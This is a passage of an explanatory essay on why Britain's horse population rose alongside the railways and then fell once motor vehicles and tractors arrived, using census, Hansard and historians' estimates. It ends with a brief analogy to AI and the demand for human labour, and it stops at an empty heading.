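# Horses as complements to railways before engines replaced them

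## What happened to horse numbers while Britain's railways grew?

Horses supplied most of the power for land transport in Britain before steam railways spread in the 1830s and 1840s, and their numbers kept rising for about sixty years afterwards. The National Army Museum's *Horse power in the First World War* puts the country's horses at just over a million in 1811 and more than 3 million in 1901. The numbers fell once motor vehicles and tractors took over the work. People now use this history as a comparison for what AI may do to the demand for human labour, because railways raised the demand for horses and later machines removed it.

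Britain ended the nineteenth century with far more horses than it had when the railways arrived. Contemporaries had been confident that the railways would leave horses without work, as Mitsuda notes in *Incapacitated Horses, Traffic Policing and Spectator Morals in Late Victorian London* (2018). Early evidence supported them, because railways did take trunk haulage, the long-distance carriage between towns, away from horses. Twenty-nine coaches worked the road between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, the year a railway opened between the two towns. A year later there were four, and by 1833 only one, according to *A horse-drawn society* (2008), a history blog post by richardjohnbr.

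One input is a *substitute* for another if demand for the other falls when the first becomes cheaper or more widely used, and a *complement* if that demand rises. The railway was a substitute for the coach horse on the Liverpool road and a complement to the cab horse waiting outside the station. Demand for either animal is a *derived demand*, because people want the horse only for what it helps to produce, such as a journey or a delivered sack of coal. If trains make coal cheaper in town, people buy more of it, and every extra ton needs a cart from the station yard. The resulting rise in demand for carts and horses is a *scale effect*. A railway can therefore put some horses out of work and create work for others. Working out which effect was larger requires a count of horses, and nobody made one for most of the century.

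### Thompson and the horses nobody counted

The standard estimates come from F.M.L. (Michael) Thompson, a historian of English landed society. He discussed the subject in his 1970 inaugural lecture at Bedford College, London, *Victorian England: the Horse Drawn Society*, and at greater length in *Nineteenth-Century Horse Sense*, published in the *Economic History Review* in 1976. According to a Victorian Web survey of writing on the Victorian horse, his work laid the groundwork for most of what followed.

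In a 1988 book that richardjohnbr quotes, Thompson restated his argument that the railways also expanded older forms of transport by generating new traffic, since horses did all the carrying to and from stations. His second cause was the need for road transport within growing towns. Together, he wrote, the two produced a "three or fourfold increase in horse-drawn traffic" on Victorian roads. The second cause matters when drawing lessons about machines from this episode, because towns would have needed some of the extra horses regardless of the railways, and the total increase doesn't show how many.

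The total number of horses is hard to establish because the government's annual return covered only those on agricultural holdings, as the agriculture minister told Parliament in a written answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 February 1929 vol 225 cc63-4W* (1929). The Board of Trade counted all horses in 1917, 1920 and 1924, but not in the nineteenth century. When a member asked for the horse population back to 1900, the ministry replied in Hansard's *HC Deb 26 March 1953 vol 513 cc102-3W* (1953) that it had returns only for farms.

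Thompson filled the gap from business and estate records. Daunton's memoir of him for the British Academy, *Michael Thompson* (2020), describes how he carefully calculated the number of horses, and the hay and oats they ate, from detailed work in archives. A working horse eats a fairly steady ration, so any total for horses implies a total for fodder. If that fodder total is more than the country could have grown or imported, the horse total is too high. The evidence seems to have been scattered, since Daunton notes that as late as 1909 London had 145 job-masters, firms that hired out horses much as car-rental companies now hire out cars.

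### Transport horses from 1851 to 1901

A post by richardjohnbr gives a series of horse numbers split by use, including commercial transport, the use that matters most here. The post cites no source for the series. The most likely source is Thompson's estimates, since the post relies on his work elsewhere, but this is a guess. The population figures in the table come from the British census.

| Great Britain | 1851 | 1901 | Growth |
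|---|---|---|---|
| Horses in commercial passenger transport | 103,000 | 464,000 | 4.5 times |
| Horses pulling freight | 161,000 | 702,000 | 4.4 times |
| Both together | 264,000 | 1,166,000 | 4.4 times |
| People | 20.8 million | 37.0 million | 1.8 times |
| Transport horses per 1,000 people | 13 | 32 | 2.5 times |

The number of transport horses grew about two and a half times as fast as the population they served. Passenger and freight horses increased at nearly the same rate, so the rise was not mainly due to cabs and omnibuses for the middle class. Growth did not slow as the railway network filled out. There were 500,000 freight horses in 1891, and their number rose by 40 per cent over the next ten years, faster than the average pace of the previous forty. It was still rising in 1911, when it reached 832,000.

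Three other pieces of evidence support this growth. Thompson described a three- or fourfold increase, a little below the 4.4 in the table, though he was referring to traffic over the whole Victorian period. He also observed that road transport employed more than twice as many people as the railways until after 1891, and the population census did record occupations, although no census recorded cab horses. Prices rose too. The London and South Western Railway paid £44 10s for a horse in 1867 and £54 17s for the same type in 1872, an increase of 23 per cent. If numbers had grown only because breeders were producing horses more cheaply, prices would have fallen. Rising numbers with rising prices mean that buyers wanted more horses. One company's purchases over five years are weak evidence for a national claim, but they are consistent with it.

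### The national total and the farm census

The figure most often given for Britain's peak horse population is about 3.25 million, in 1901. The economic historian Gregory Clark gives it in a 2008 passage reproduced on a transport-geography page, *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. Clark writes of "England", but the number must be for Britain as a whole, because Ward's *Historical geographies of the horse in Britain* gives a British peak of 3.3 million. Clark also calls all of these animals working horses, but the National Army Museum's similar total includes racehorses and Shetland ponies, so it seems safer to read his figure as covering horses of every kind.

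Official statistics for the same year show fewer than half as many. The agricultural census of 1901, tabulated in A Vision of Britain through Time's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census*, recorded 1,089,418 horses used for agriculture and 422,013 "other horses", or 1.51 million altogether. The census form had no category for town horses that pulled cabs, vans or buses. The "other horses" were young farm animals not yet trained to work, as the figures for Middlesex, the county that historically included London north of the Thames, show. A Vision of Britain through Time lists 1,327 other horses there in 1901, which is exactly the total of the 935 unbroken horses aged a year or more and the 392 younger ones in its more detailed table for the county, *Categories of horse as reported by the Agricultural Census*.

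That leaves about 1.74 million horses outside the farm census. The commercial transport series accounts for 1.17 million, so the remaining 570,000 or so would have to be private carriage and riding horses, pit ponies, canal horses and army mounts. According to richardjohnbr, 12 people in every 1,000 owned a private horse-drawn vehicle in 1902, or roughly 440,000 owners in a population of 37 million. If each kept one horse, private carriages alone would account for most of the remainder. This estimate could be too high, because some owners were farmers whose horses the census had already counted and others hired horses from job-masters, or too low, because some kept a pair. Still, the components plausibly add up to about 3.25 million.

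Relative to the human population, the total number of horses changed less than the number of transport horses did. Britain's population multiplied by 3.1, from about 12 million in 1811 to 37 million in 1901, when there were 3.25 million horses, or 88 per 1,000 people. If "just over a million" horses in 1811 means 1.05 million, the ratio was the same in both years; if it means more, the ratio fell. Horses in the agricultural census clearly declined relative to population, from 48 per 1,000 people in 1871 to 41 in 1901, because their number rose by a fifth while the population rose by two-fifths. Transport horses per person more than doubled in the half-century to 1901. The growth that made Victorian Britain a horse-drawn society therefore took place on the streets, and the overall ratio of horses to people does not show it.

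### London as a test

London is the best place to test how reliable numbers built this way are, because so many people tried to count its horses. Their totals for the years around 1900 range from 50,000 to 450,000, though the lowest ones left out many horses.

In a 2005 article that Mitsuda summarises, the economist Ralph Turvey estimated that London had about 11,000 horses at the start of the nineteenth century, over 70,000 by the middle and 200,000 at the end, when there was one for roughly every twenty Londoners. The Victorian Web repeats the first and last figures but adds no independent support. London had no railway until 1836, so trains did not cause all of the early rise.

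A century before Turvey, the usual estimate of the number of horses in London was higher. *The Horse World of London*, Gordon's 1893 survey of the capital's horse trades, put it at over 300,000, and richardjohnbr still uses that figure in a later version of the blog post. Such estimates usually multiply the number of vehicles by the number of horses each one needs. London had 1,300 omnibuses in 1850, for instance, and each took 11 horses a day to keep running, which makes 14,300 omnibus horses. The police had issued 11,297 cab licences, and a properly worked cab had two horses, but Gordon warned that doubling the number of licences gave an exaggerated answer.

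An 1894 article in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past added up London's horses trade by trade and reached only 80,000. It allowed 20,000 for omnibuses, 10,000 for trams, 15,000 for cabs and 27,000 for carriers, with smaller numbers for brewers, coal merchants and the parish dust carts. The writer gave everything else 2,000, which he admitted was a rough guess. That is too few for a city whose butchers, bakers and milkmen all delivered by horse, and the list omits private carriages. Gordon's evidence from the City of London also points to a higher total. A count in 1891 found 92,372 vehicles entering that one square mile in a day, and after discounting for repeat journeys he reckoned that over 100,000 horses had crossed the boundary. Stokes's *Encabsulation* gives a still lower figure of 50,000 for 1900. This is close to the 1894 article's 45,000 for omnibuses, trams and cabs, and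 looks like a count of passenger horses mistaken for the total.

The figure of 450,000, at the other end of the range, has little support. Commercial Motor's *London's 110,000 Horses*, a 1910 article in a motor-trade journal, attributed it to statistics "widely quoted in official circles" four or five years earlier. The journal's own estimate for 1910 was 110,000, supposedly correct to within about 5 per cent. The two numbers cannot both be right, because they imply that London lost 340,000 horses in about five years. The article itself reports far smaller changes. Motor cabs had replaced some 6,000 horse cabs, or 12,000 horses at two per cab, and the largest omnibus company was shedding 60 horses a week, or about 3,000 a year. Vans and trams would add to these losses, but hardly tenfold. A motor-trade journal also had good reason to exaggerate the decline.

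The national figures also help in choosing between the estimates. In 1901 Britain had about 47 horses outside the farm census for every 1,000 people. The County of London had 4.5 million people, so Turvey's estimate of 200,000 horses works out at 44 per 1,000, and the estimate of 450,000 at about 100. A rich trading city might well have kept more horses per person than the national average, but twice as many is hard to believe when London also had the country's densest suburban railways. Gordon's estimate of 300,000 is 66 per 1,000 using the county's population, but 46 using Greater London's 6.6 million, so he and Turvey may differ mainly in where they drew London's boundary.

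Any single figure could easily be off by half. The growth estimate is more reliable, though 4.4 times may be too high. Turvey's estimates for London rise 2.9 times from the middle of the century to its end, so both series can be right only if London's share of the nation's transport horses shrank a good deal. The national figure for 1851 may also be too low. Even if the number of transport horses across Britain grew only as fast as Turvey's London estimates, it outpaced the population, which grew 1.8 times. The estimates would have to overstate growth by a factor of two and a half to cancel the rise in horses per person, and none of the evidence on traffic, employment or horse prices suggests an error that large.

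## Why did railways need more horses?

Trains carried goods only between stations, so heavy loads needed a horse and cart for the last mile or two to a shop, market or front door. Thompson, quoted by richardjohnbr, compared railways without carriages and carts to "stranded whales". Trains replaced horses on the long trunk routes but left them the trips to and from stations. Whether horses then had more or less work depended on how much traffic grew.

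### More traffic, and a horse at each end

Traffic grew a great deal. The Annual Register for 1832, reproduced in The Peel Web's *The benefits of railways*, compared the Liverpool and Manchester Railway with the coaches it replaced. The cheapest seat cost 3s 6d instead of 5s, and the journey took an hour and three-quarters instead of four hours. The coaches could carry at most 688 people a day, while the railway carried more than 1,000 on average. According to an early account of the line on The Peel Web, its promoters had told a Commons committee that they expected only about half as many passengers as the coaches could carry.

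Dionysius Lardner, a science writer of the 1830s, looked for a law governing such increases. Grace's Guide's *Engineers and Mechanics Encyclopedia 1839* summarises his results for three routes, where passenger numbers each rose about fourfold. Between Newcastle and Hexham they rose from 1,700 to 7,000, and between Dublin and Kingstown from 800 a day to 3,300. The Dublin line charged more than the road vehicles had, so Lardner concluded that passengers cared more about saving time than saving money. A comparison of road and rail therefore has to count travellers' time as well as fares.

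Every extra passenger or ton of goods had to get to one station and away from another. In *Horsepower in the Railway Age*, Henry (2025) attributes the rise in horse numbers to this feeder traffic. The traffic was already congesting London by 1846, when a witness told Parliament that the warehouses handling railway goods had become "suction-pipes", drawing the City's whole trade to the stations in carts and wagons. *Railways and Transport*, from the University of St Andrews, quotes his evidence and adds that nearly a thousand commercial vehicles gathered at the Camden Town goods station alone.

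Railway companies also bought horses themselves, for cartage (carrying goods by road to and from the station) and shunting (moving wagons about a yard). Historic England's *Dray horses at the 'Mint Stables', Paddington Station, Westminster, London* describes the companies as the country's largest users of horses. At the peak in 1913, they owned 27,826 horses for these two jobs, according to Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse*. The historian David Edgerton points out in *The Shock of the Old* that even in 1924 the London, Midland and Scottish Railway had as many horses as locomotives, about 10,000 of each.

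These are large stables for single firms, but 27,826 is only about 3 per cent of the 832,000 horses that pulled freight in 1911. If feeder traffic accounts for much of the national rise, most of the horses doing that work must have belonged to other businesses. Coal merchants, for example, kept 300 at King's Cross station alone, according to The Victorian Web.

### How much traffic has to grow

An example with invented numbers compares the horse work a railway removes with the work it adds. Suppose 100 loads a month travel by road between two towns. Each takes 10 horse-days on the trunk route and 1 horse-day for local delivery, for a total of 1,100 horse-days. A railway then opens and takes all the trunk haulage, so each load needs only 2 horse-days, one at each station. If traffic stays at 100 loads, horse work falls by more than four-fifths, to 200 horse-days. If traffic grows to 550 loads,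 horse work returns to 1,100 horse-days, and any further growth raises it above the old level.

In general, horse work rises only if traffic grows by a larger factor than the factor by which horse work per load falls:

traffic after ÷ traffic before > horse-days per load by road ÷ horse-days per load by rail

In the example the right-hand side is 11 ÷ 2, or 5.5. A fourfold increase like those Lardner found would not be enough.

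The threshold may have been lower for passengers, because a cab uses a horse much less efficiently than a coach does. The Annual Register's figures imply that each coach on the 31-mile Liverpool road carried about 24 passengers a day. If four horses drew each coach, they did 124 horse-miles of work, or about 5 per passenger. A railway passenger who took a cab alone for one mile at each end used 2 horse-miles. Traffic therefore had to grow about 2.6 times for total horse work to increase, and it grew fourfold. This rough estimate assumes that every railway passenger took a cab and that coach passengers walked to the inn. If half the railway passengers also walked, the threshold doubles to 5.2, and total horse work would have fallen.

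Railways most easily created work for horses when they carried goods that horses had never hauled over long distances. London's fish used to arrive by boat at Billingsgate market. Once trains brought it from ports such as Hull and Grimsby, horses had to cart it from the terminus to the market, as The History of London's *Horses and carriages in the Victorian era* explains. Horses therefore gained work even if Londoners ate no more fish than before. Similarly, much of London's milk had come from cows kept in the city, but by the late 1870s the railways brought in more than all other sources combined, according to *Growth of London's railway milk trade, c. 1845-1914* (1978). Dairymen already delivered to customers' doors, so the extra work for horses was the journey from the station to the dairy.

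### Where horses lost their work

Coaching collapsed on roads that ran alongside a new railway, such as the road between Liverpool and Manchester. Some of the 29 coaches on that road in early 1830 seem to have been part-time services, because the Annual Register counted 22 regular coaches and about seven occasional extras, and Grace's Guide gives 26. All three accounts agree that only one coach survived, and the Annual Register adds that it mainly carried parcels.

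Doncaster, a staging town on the Great North Road, had 258 horses in 1839 and 60 in 1845, after five years of railway connections. richardjohnbr calls 258 the town's total horse population, but it seems to cover only the coaching and carrying trades. Seven four-horse coaches, 20 two-horse coaches and 100 post horses, which travellers hired from stage to stage, account for 168 horses. The other 90 would be ten for each of the town's nine stage wagons. By 1845 one four-horse coach, three wagons and 12 post horses were still working, and property in the town had lost 25 to 30 per cent of its value.

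Roads that led to a station did much better. Coach owners moved their vehicles onto these roads and sold combined coach and rail journeys, and some increased their business. The geographer David Turnock writes that country carriers flourished on these feeder routes for the rest of the century. Henry Mayhew, a journalist who interviewed London's working poor, reported in *London Labour and the London Poor, volume 3* that his informants expected the next census to show a large national fall in the number of carriers, because goods had moved to the railways. But they believed the London trade was growing faster than ever, since goods from the country could reach the capital more easily. The gains did little for places like Doncaster, whose inns and stables had depended on through traffic.

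### Horse prices and early forecasts

The price the London and South Western Railway paid for a horse rose 23 per cent between 1867 and 1872, probably partly because horses were in short supply. A House of Lords committee investigated the shortage in 1873, and The Spectator reported its finding that roadsters, the horses used for ordinary road work, were expensive because farmers were not breeding them. The number of farm horses in England had fallen from 977,707 to 962,548 in two years, and the magazine thought that farmers made more money from bullocks than from cart-horses.

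With supply this tight, the price rise is poor evidence of how fast demand was growing. It also does not show why buyers wanted the horses.

Coach owners disagreed about the effect railways would have. One leading owner thought "annihilation" the best word for it, and on the trunk roads he was right. But Edward Sherman, one of the largest coach proprietors in England, predicted in April 1839 that there would be at least as much work for horses after railways had driven most coaches off the long-distance routes as before, because of "the extra ordinary quantity of omnibuses and cabs" appearing on the streets. His forecast held up well, as the number of omnibuses in London rose from 620 in 1838 to 1,300 in 1850.

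Sherman's reasoning supports the feeder argument less than it first appears to, because he pointed to omnibuses and cabs in general, and many of their passengers were not travelling to or from a station.

### How much of the rise did railways cause?

Thompson gave two causes, feeder traffic and, second to it, transport within towns. Edgerton names much the same two but gives more weight to the towns. In his account, economic development and urbanisation brought more horse-buses, horse-trams and carriages, and horses also made the short hauls that trains and ships left over.

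For passengers in London, the evidence favours Edgerton. A survey in 1854 found that 88,000 people went to work by omnibus and 54,000 by suburban train, while 400,000 walked. Even if all the train passengers also took an omnibus, 34,000 omnibus passengers did not take a train. The Metropolitan Railway, the first underground line, later competed with omnibuses for passengers on the same routes. It carried 25 million passengers a year, while the main omnibus company still carried 40 million, according to the University of St Andrews.

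The pattern was similar near the end of the century. Gordon's 1893 survey of Victorian London shows that the number of omnibuses rose by 17 per cent in three years while the number of cabs fell. Cabs did more of the station work than omnibuses, and Gordon noted that the four-wheeled cabs waiting at stations were busy enough to need two horses a day. If traffic to and from stations had been driving growth in those years, the number of cabs should have risen too.

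The growth of horse trams also owed little to steam railways. London's first tram service opened in 1870. Smooth rails in the street let a tram carry more passengers than an omnibus with the same number of horses. London Transport Museum's *Public transport in Victorian London* describes how operators cut fares to a penny a mile, which brought public transport within reach of many more working people. The saving from rails had the same scale effect as in the worked example.

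Edgerton's "economic development" presumably includes rising incomes, which clearly mattered in the early decades. The number of people per 1,000 who owned a private horse-drawn vehicle rose from about 4 in 1840 to 14 in 1870, then slipped to 12 by 1902. London's private carriages still used about 40,000 horses in 1891, according to Gordon's estimate, which Victorian London reproduces. But by then private ownership had stopped growing relative to population, while the number of commercial transport horses was still growing. After 1870, higher incomes must have raised demand for horses mainly through purchases such as omnibus rides and delivered goods, and some of those goods had come by train.

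The case that railways increased demand for horses is stronger for freight, which used more horses than commercial passenger transport did. Freight such as coal had to be carted from the station, whereas passengers could walk. But carts also moved goods between docks, factories, warehouses and shops, and according to the St Andrews account, horse-drawn vehicles did most of the distribution within ten miles of London, often in direct competition with the railways.

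By a rough calculation, town growth alone could explain a little over half of the increase in Britain's transport horses that the national series shows. According to the census, about half the people of England and Wales lived in towns in 1851 and just over three-quarters in 1901, and the town population grew about 2.8-fold. If the number of transport horses had grown at the same rate, it would have risen from 264,000 to about 740,000. Feeder traffic, higher incomes and cheap trams would have to explain the rest, which could be smaller because the 1851 horse figure may be too low.

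Railways also increased the demand for horses indirectly, by helping towns grow. Trains brought Victorian towns food, fuel and work. The Annual Register reported that within two years of the Liverpool line's opening, new coal pits and factories had appeared along it and land there was selling for building at three times its former value. A horse delivering bread in a new suburb carried nothing to or from a station, but the suburb might not have existed without the railway. Counting only the horses that served stations therefore understates the railways' effect, though counting every horse in a town with a station would greatly overstate it.

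Historians could best separate the causes by comparing similar towns that got their first station at different dates. The census recorded occupations, so they could check whether the number of carters and cabmen rose faster in towns with a new station than in towns that did not have one yet. Railway companies tended to build first to places that were already growing, which would exaggerate the station's apparent effect. Towns that got a station only because they lay between two cities would give a fairer test, although the comparison would also need to count the jobs lost in old coaching towns.

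A more direct method for freight is to divide the tons arriving at a city's goods stations each year, which station records could show, by the tons one horse could cart in a year. This would give the number of horses the stations needed, which could be compared with the city's total. The 1891 traffic count in the City of London can't be used for this because it recorded how many vehicles entered, but not where they had come from.

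## Why did engines end the growth?

Locomotives had to stay on their tracks, but motor vehicles could go almost anywhere a cart could, including to the shop door. They could therefore replace horses on the short trips that railways had multiplied, and tractors could later replace horses in the fields. Britain had about 3.25 million horses in 1901. Censuses counted 1,875,215 in 1924 and 1,246,048 in 1934, according to *Fewer Horses* (1935) in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian newspaper.

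Electric trams ran on rails, as trains did, but they competed with horses because they ran in the streets where horses worked. London opened its first electric line in 1901. By 1914 its trams carried 800 million passengers a year and horse trams had disappeared, according to London Transport Museum's *On the Surface 1900-1945*. Electric trams, rather than petrol engines, therefore replaced some of the horses that pulled passengers.

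### Passengers first, goods later

London had almost 4,000 horse buses in 1899, as Gardner notes in *Pity the poor horses*. The city's largest bus company introduced its B-type motor bus in 1910, after its chief engineer concluded that London traffic needed a rugged vehicle that could stop and start all day. There were 2,500 in service by 1913, according to London Transport Museum's *The motor bus*. The last horse bus ran on 4 August 1914.

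Wealthy families at first bought cars as well as carriages. In December 1902 the Manchester coachbuilder Joseph Cockshoot and Co. told its shareholders that customers were doing this and that their carriages would therefore last much longer. By the end of 1909 the firm had put its remaining carriage stock up for auction. *Adapting to the emergence of the automobile*, a history of the firm, also cites the census of occupations for England and Wales, in which the number of chauffeurs and other motor drivers rose from 623 in 1901 to 43,094 in 1911. Employment in horse-drawn transport also rose over that decade, from 347,655 to 374,587, although the number of cabmen, grooms and stablemen in public transport fell by a third. The growth was in haulage, which fits the rise in freight horses to 832,000 in 1911. Motor drivers roughly equalled horse drivers in number only by 1921.

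*The delayed decline of the horse in the twentieth century* is a chapter by the transport historian Theo Barker in Thompson's collection *Horses in European Economic History*. In a later book, he and Dorian Gerhold argued that motors quickly replaced horses in private and public passenger transport but spread much more slowly in haulage.

Lorries were slow to replace horses in haulage, even though they were much faster. Commercial Motor's *Motor Time v Horse Time* compared the two for a wholesale grocer. A horse van averaged three miles an hour with two or three tons, and a lorry 10 to 12 miles an hour with three or four tons, so the lorry did about five times as much work while moving. But a delivery round included many stops, when the lorry lost this advantage. Hansard's *Horses and Motor Vehicles* (1927) records the Postmaster General telling Parliament that horses were more economical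 than motors "under certain conditions". London's mail service still used 771 horses that year, down from 1,369 in 1913. Its motor fleet fell from 156 vehicles before the war to 74 in 1922, then grew to 384 by 1927.

Railway companies also kept many of their horses. They owned 27,826 in 1913 and 9,077 in 1945, a fall of two-thirds, according to Jane Badger Books. The LMS Society, which studies the London, Midland and Scottish Railway (LMS), dates the second figure to 1946 and shows that it omits 238 shunting horses, but including them would still leave a fall of about two-thirds. The LMS increased its number of road horses in 1924, from 9,370 to 9,870. British railways retired their last horse in 1967.

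The number of working horses on British farms fell by 28 per cent between 1901 and 1931, from 1,089,418 to 783,759, according to A Vision of Britain through Time. Tractors explain little of that fall. England and Wales had fewer than 20,000 of them in 1930, according to the agricultural economist D.H. Evans in *Horses on Farms Today* (1951). He attributed the decline before the late 1930s chiefly to a smaller area of ploughed land and to motor lorries on the roads. Lorries reduced demand for the heavy horses that farmers bred to sell to the towns, so farmers had less reason to raise them. Railway companies, for instance, had usually bought five-year-olds that had spent their early years on a farm.

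Tractors quickly replaced horses on farms in England and Wales between 1939 and 1950. The number of tractors rose by 209,000, while the number of working horses fell from 549,000 to 289,000. Horses supplied 39 per cent of the pulling power available on farms in 1939 but only 5 per cent in 1950. *Coordinating Decline* (Elsaesser, 2020) describes the horse's disappearance as rapid in towns and much slower in agriculture. That is true of horses that pulled buses and cabs, but those that pulled vans and carts in towns lasted much longer.

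### A forecast for London in 1915

The 1910 Commercial Motor article that put London's horses at 110,000 also predicted that the County of London would have only some 26,000 left before the end of 1915, and that nearly all the omnibus horses would be gone three years before that. The journal welcomed this, calling the trend "material consolation" for the motor industry after a long campaign, and hoped that the centenary of Waterloo would bring a victory of "metal over bone and muscle".

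The omnibus forecast was wrong by less than two years. The forecast for all horses is harder to check, because nobody seems to have counted London's horses in 1915. When an MP asked ten years later for figures covering the previous two decades, the Home Secretary had none (Hansard, *Horse Traffic London*). The nearest estimate, based on a 1934 census, is 33,500 horses in Greater London, made up of 20,500 van and cart horses and 13,000 cobs and ponies (Hansard written answer, 1939). That is more than 26,000 nearly two decades after the deadline, but Greater London is much larger than the county.

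The national census allows a rough correction, since it shows that the number of van horses in Britain fell by 60 per cent between 1924 and 1934. If London's fell at the same rate, Greater London had about 51,000 van and cart horses in 1924. More than half of Greater London's people lived in the county, so the county's share by population would be at least 26,000, not counting ponies. The docks, markets and main goods stations probably made its true share larger. The forecast therefore seems to have been about ten years too early, or more.

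Other evidence makes 1915 look much too soon. Horses pulled 77 per cent of the vehicles entering the City of London in 1911, according to Evans, and in 1914 they still made most of the capital's deliveries. Commercial Motor's own 1922 article *The Horse—Why?* conceded that a very large number of horses were still at work, some for big firms that knew motor transport well. The journal had based its forecast on the plans of the main omnibus company, large carriers, railways and leading stores, but small traders and even some of the large firms moved more slowly.

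The forecast was right about the direction of change. A 1930 traffic count recorded about 30 per cent fewer horse-drawn vehicles than a 1927 count, according to Hansard's *London Traffic Horse Drawn Vehicles*. By 1937 they made up 2.2 per cent of London's traffic.

### The slow improvement of the tractor

American farmers bought tractors earlier than British farmers did, but they still took decades to give up horses. The petrol tractors of the 1900s were huge and modelled on steam ploughs. They could plough and harrow but could not weed between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes how manufacturers removed these limits one at a time. The Fordson of 1917 was the first mass-produced tractor. The Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose model able to work among row crops, and one of the first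 with a power take-off, a shaft that drives the machine being towed. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. General-purpose models rose from 38 per cent of tractor sales in 1935 to 85 per cent in 1940.

Even so, 53 per cent of American farms in 1940 had horses or mules and no tractor. Another 19 per cent had both, fewer than 5 per cent had only a tractor, and the rest had neither. These percentages overstate the horse's importance, because large farms tended to buy tractors first. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that tractors already supplied about two-thirds of total pulling power.

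| Pulling power on US farms | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and mules (million horsepower) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 16.5 | 13.6 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| Tractors (million horsepower) | no figure | 2.5 | 11.0 | 25.0 | 54.9 | 86.3 |
| Tractors' share of the total | no figure | 11% | 40% | 65% | 88% | 97% |

The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and had fallen below 3 million by 1960. Yet farms had more than four times as much pulling power in 1960 as in 1910, on roughly the same area of harvested cropland. Farmers used much more power as it became cheaper, just as people had used more transport when railways made it cheaper, but this time machines rather than horses met the extra demand.

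### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

A tractor that was better than a horse at every job could still have left the horse with useful work, because of what economists call *comparative advantage*. Even if one producer is better at everything, two producers can get more done when each specialises in the task that requires it to give up less of the other task's output.

Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (one ton-mile is a ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with both has 3 acres to plough each day and hires out any spare capacity for haulage. If the tractor ploughs all 3 acres, it can haul 20 ton-miles in the remaining two-fifths of the day. If the horse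 ploughs one of them, the tractor has three-fifths of the day left and can haul 30. The horse's work is therefore worth 10 ton-miles of haulage a day.

Whether the farmer should keep the horse depends on what those 10 ton-miles earn. At 10 cents a ton-mile they earn a dollar, so a horse whose upkeep is 60 cents a day is worth keeping. If more tractors come to the district and haulage falls to 4 cents, the same horse ploughing the same acre earns only 40 cents, and the farmer loses money by keeping it. The horse's comparative advantage in ploughing still makes that the best job for a horse the farmer already has, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will cover the horse's upkeep.

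In a passage reproduced in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, Gregory Clark wrote that there was always some wage at which horses could have stayed in work, but that it was too low to pay for their feed.

The example leaves out the driver, whose wages made the horse less competitive. Evans estimated that an hour's work by a man and a horse cost about three-fifths as much as an hour's work by a man with a tractor. The horse was cheaper only on jobs where it did more than three-fifths as much work per hour as a tractor. At the ploughing speeds in the example it does one-fifth as much, so an acre costs three times as much to plough by horse. But a tractor carrying fodder to livestock was not much faster than a horse-drawn cart. On the East Midlands farms that Evans surveyed between 1948 and 1950, carting took up 62 per cent of the horses' working hours and ploughing less than 8 per cent.

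Each job that went to a tractor also made the horse's remaining work more expensive, because the horse had to be fed even on idle days. Between the first and second years of the survey, average work per horse fell from 619 hours to 533, and the cost of an hour's work rose from a little over 9d to about 1s. Six horses on three of the farms averaged only 77 hours each in the second year, and their work cost about 4s an hour. Their owners seem to have kept them mainly for emergencies.

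### Why cheaper hay was not enough

The price of hay in the United States halved between 1910 and 1930, which cut the largest part of a horse's upkeep cost. Tractors helped lower the price. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, so replacing horses freed land for other crops, and Olmstead and Rhode argue that the extra output pushed crop prices down. Horses also became cheaper to buy, and by 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half as much as in 1915, after adjusting for inflation. These lower prices helped horses compete for longer, even in places with few tractors. When farmers on the Great Plains switched to tractors, horses and feed became cheaper in the South, which delayed the switch there.

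A horse could presumably pull as much in 1930 as in 1910, so cheap feed makes its decline harder to explain. The falling value of its work, as in the haulage example, is part of the explanation, but there is no obvious reason why that value should have fallen faster than the price of hay. The other upkeep costs may have been decisive, because tractors did not make stabling, shoeing or veterinary care cheaper, and someone still had to feed and groom the horse every day.

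The evidence is mixed on whether feed or labour was the deciding cost. Feed made up just over two-thirds of upkeep in Evans's survey and the labour of looking after the horses about a quarter, but those horses did little work and many spent most of the year at grass, so they needed far less attention than a team in daily use. American figures suggest that labour mattered more. According to government estimates cited by Olmstead and Rhode, tractors were saving 940 million hours of field work a year by 1944, compared with 1917–21, and another 760 million hours of caring for animals. Looking after horses and mules therefore accounted for nearly half the labour saved, and cheap hay could not reduce that cost. Clark's claim that horses could not earn their feed is probably too strong, because a horse could earn its feed and still lose its owner money if it did not also cover the labour of its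 care.

Improvements to the tractor may have mattered more than any of these costs. In Olmstead and Rhode's statistical model, falling tractor and fuel prices relative to farm wages account for about 22 per cent of the tractor's spread between 1920 and 1960, and larger farms account for 8 per cent. Most of the rest was associated only with the passage of time, which would include better designs but also any other changes the model did not measure.

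Horse numbers fell more slowly than the demand for new horses. An owner would keep a grown horse as long as its work covered its upkeep, but a breeder also had to recover the cost of raising a colt for several years before it could work. Olmstead and Rhode found that breeding fell sharply as the price of a mature horse fell relative to the cost of rearing one. In England and Wales, the number of horses under a year old on farms dropped by 80 per cent between 1939 and 1950, while the number of working horses dropped by 48 per cent. Many of the horses still working in 1950 had been bred when the prospects looked better.

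## Does the same sequence apply to people and AI?

Breeders responded to falling demand by raising fewer horses, but human populations do not adjust to employers' needs. If AI lowers the demand for human work, just as many people will still need an income, so the human counterpart to falling horse numbers would be falling wages and employment. The same sequence would mean that AI first raises what people can earn by working and later pushes it below what they need to live on.

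### From tractors back to railways

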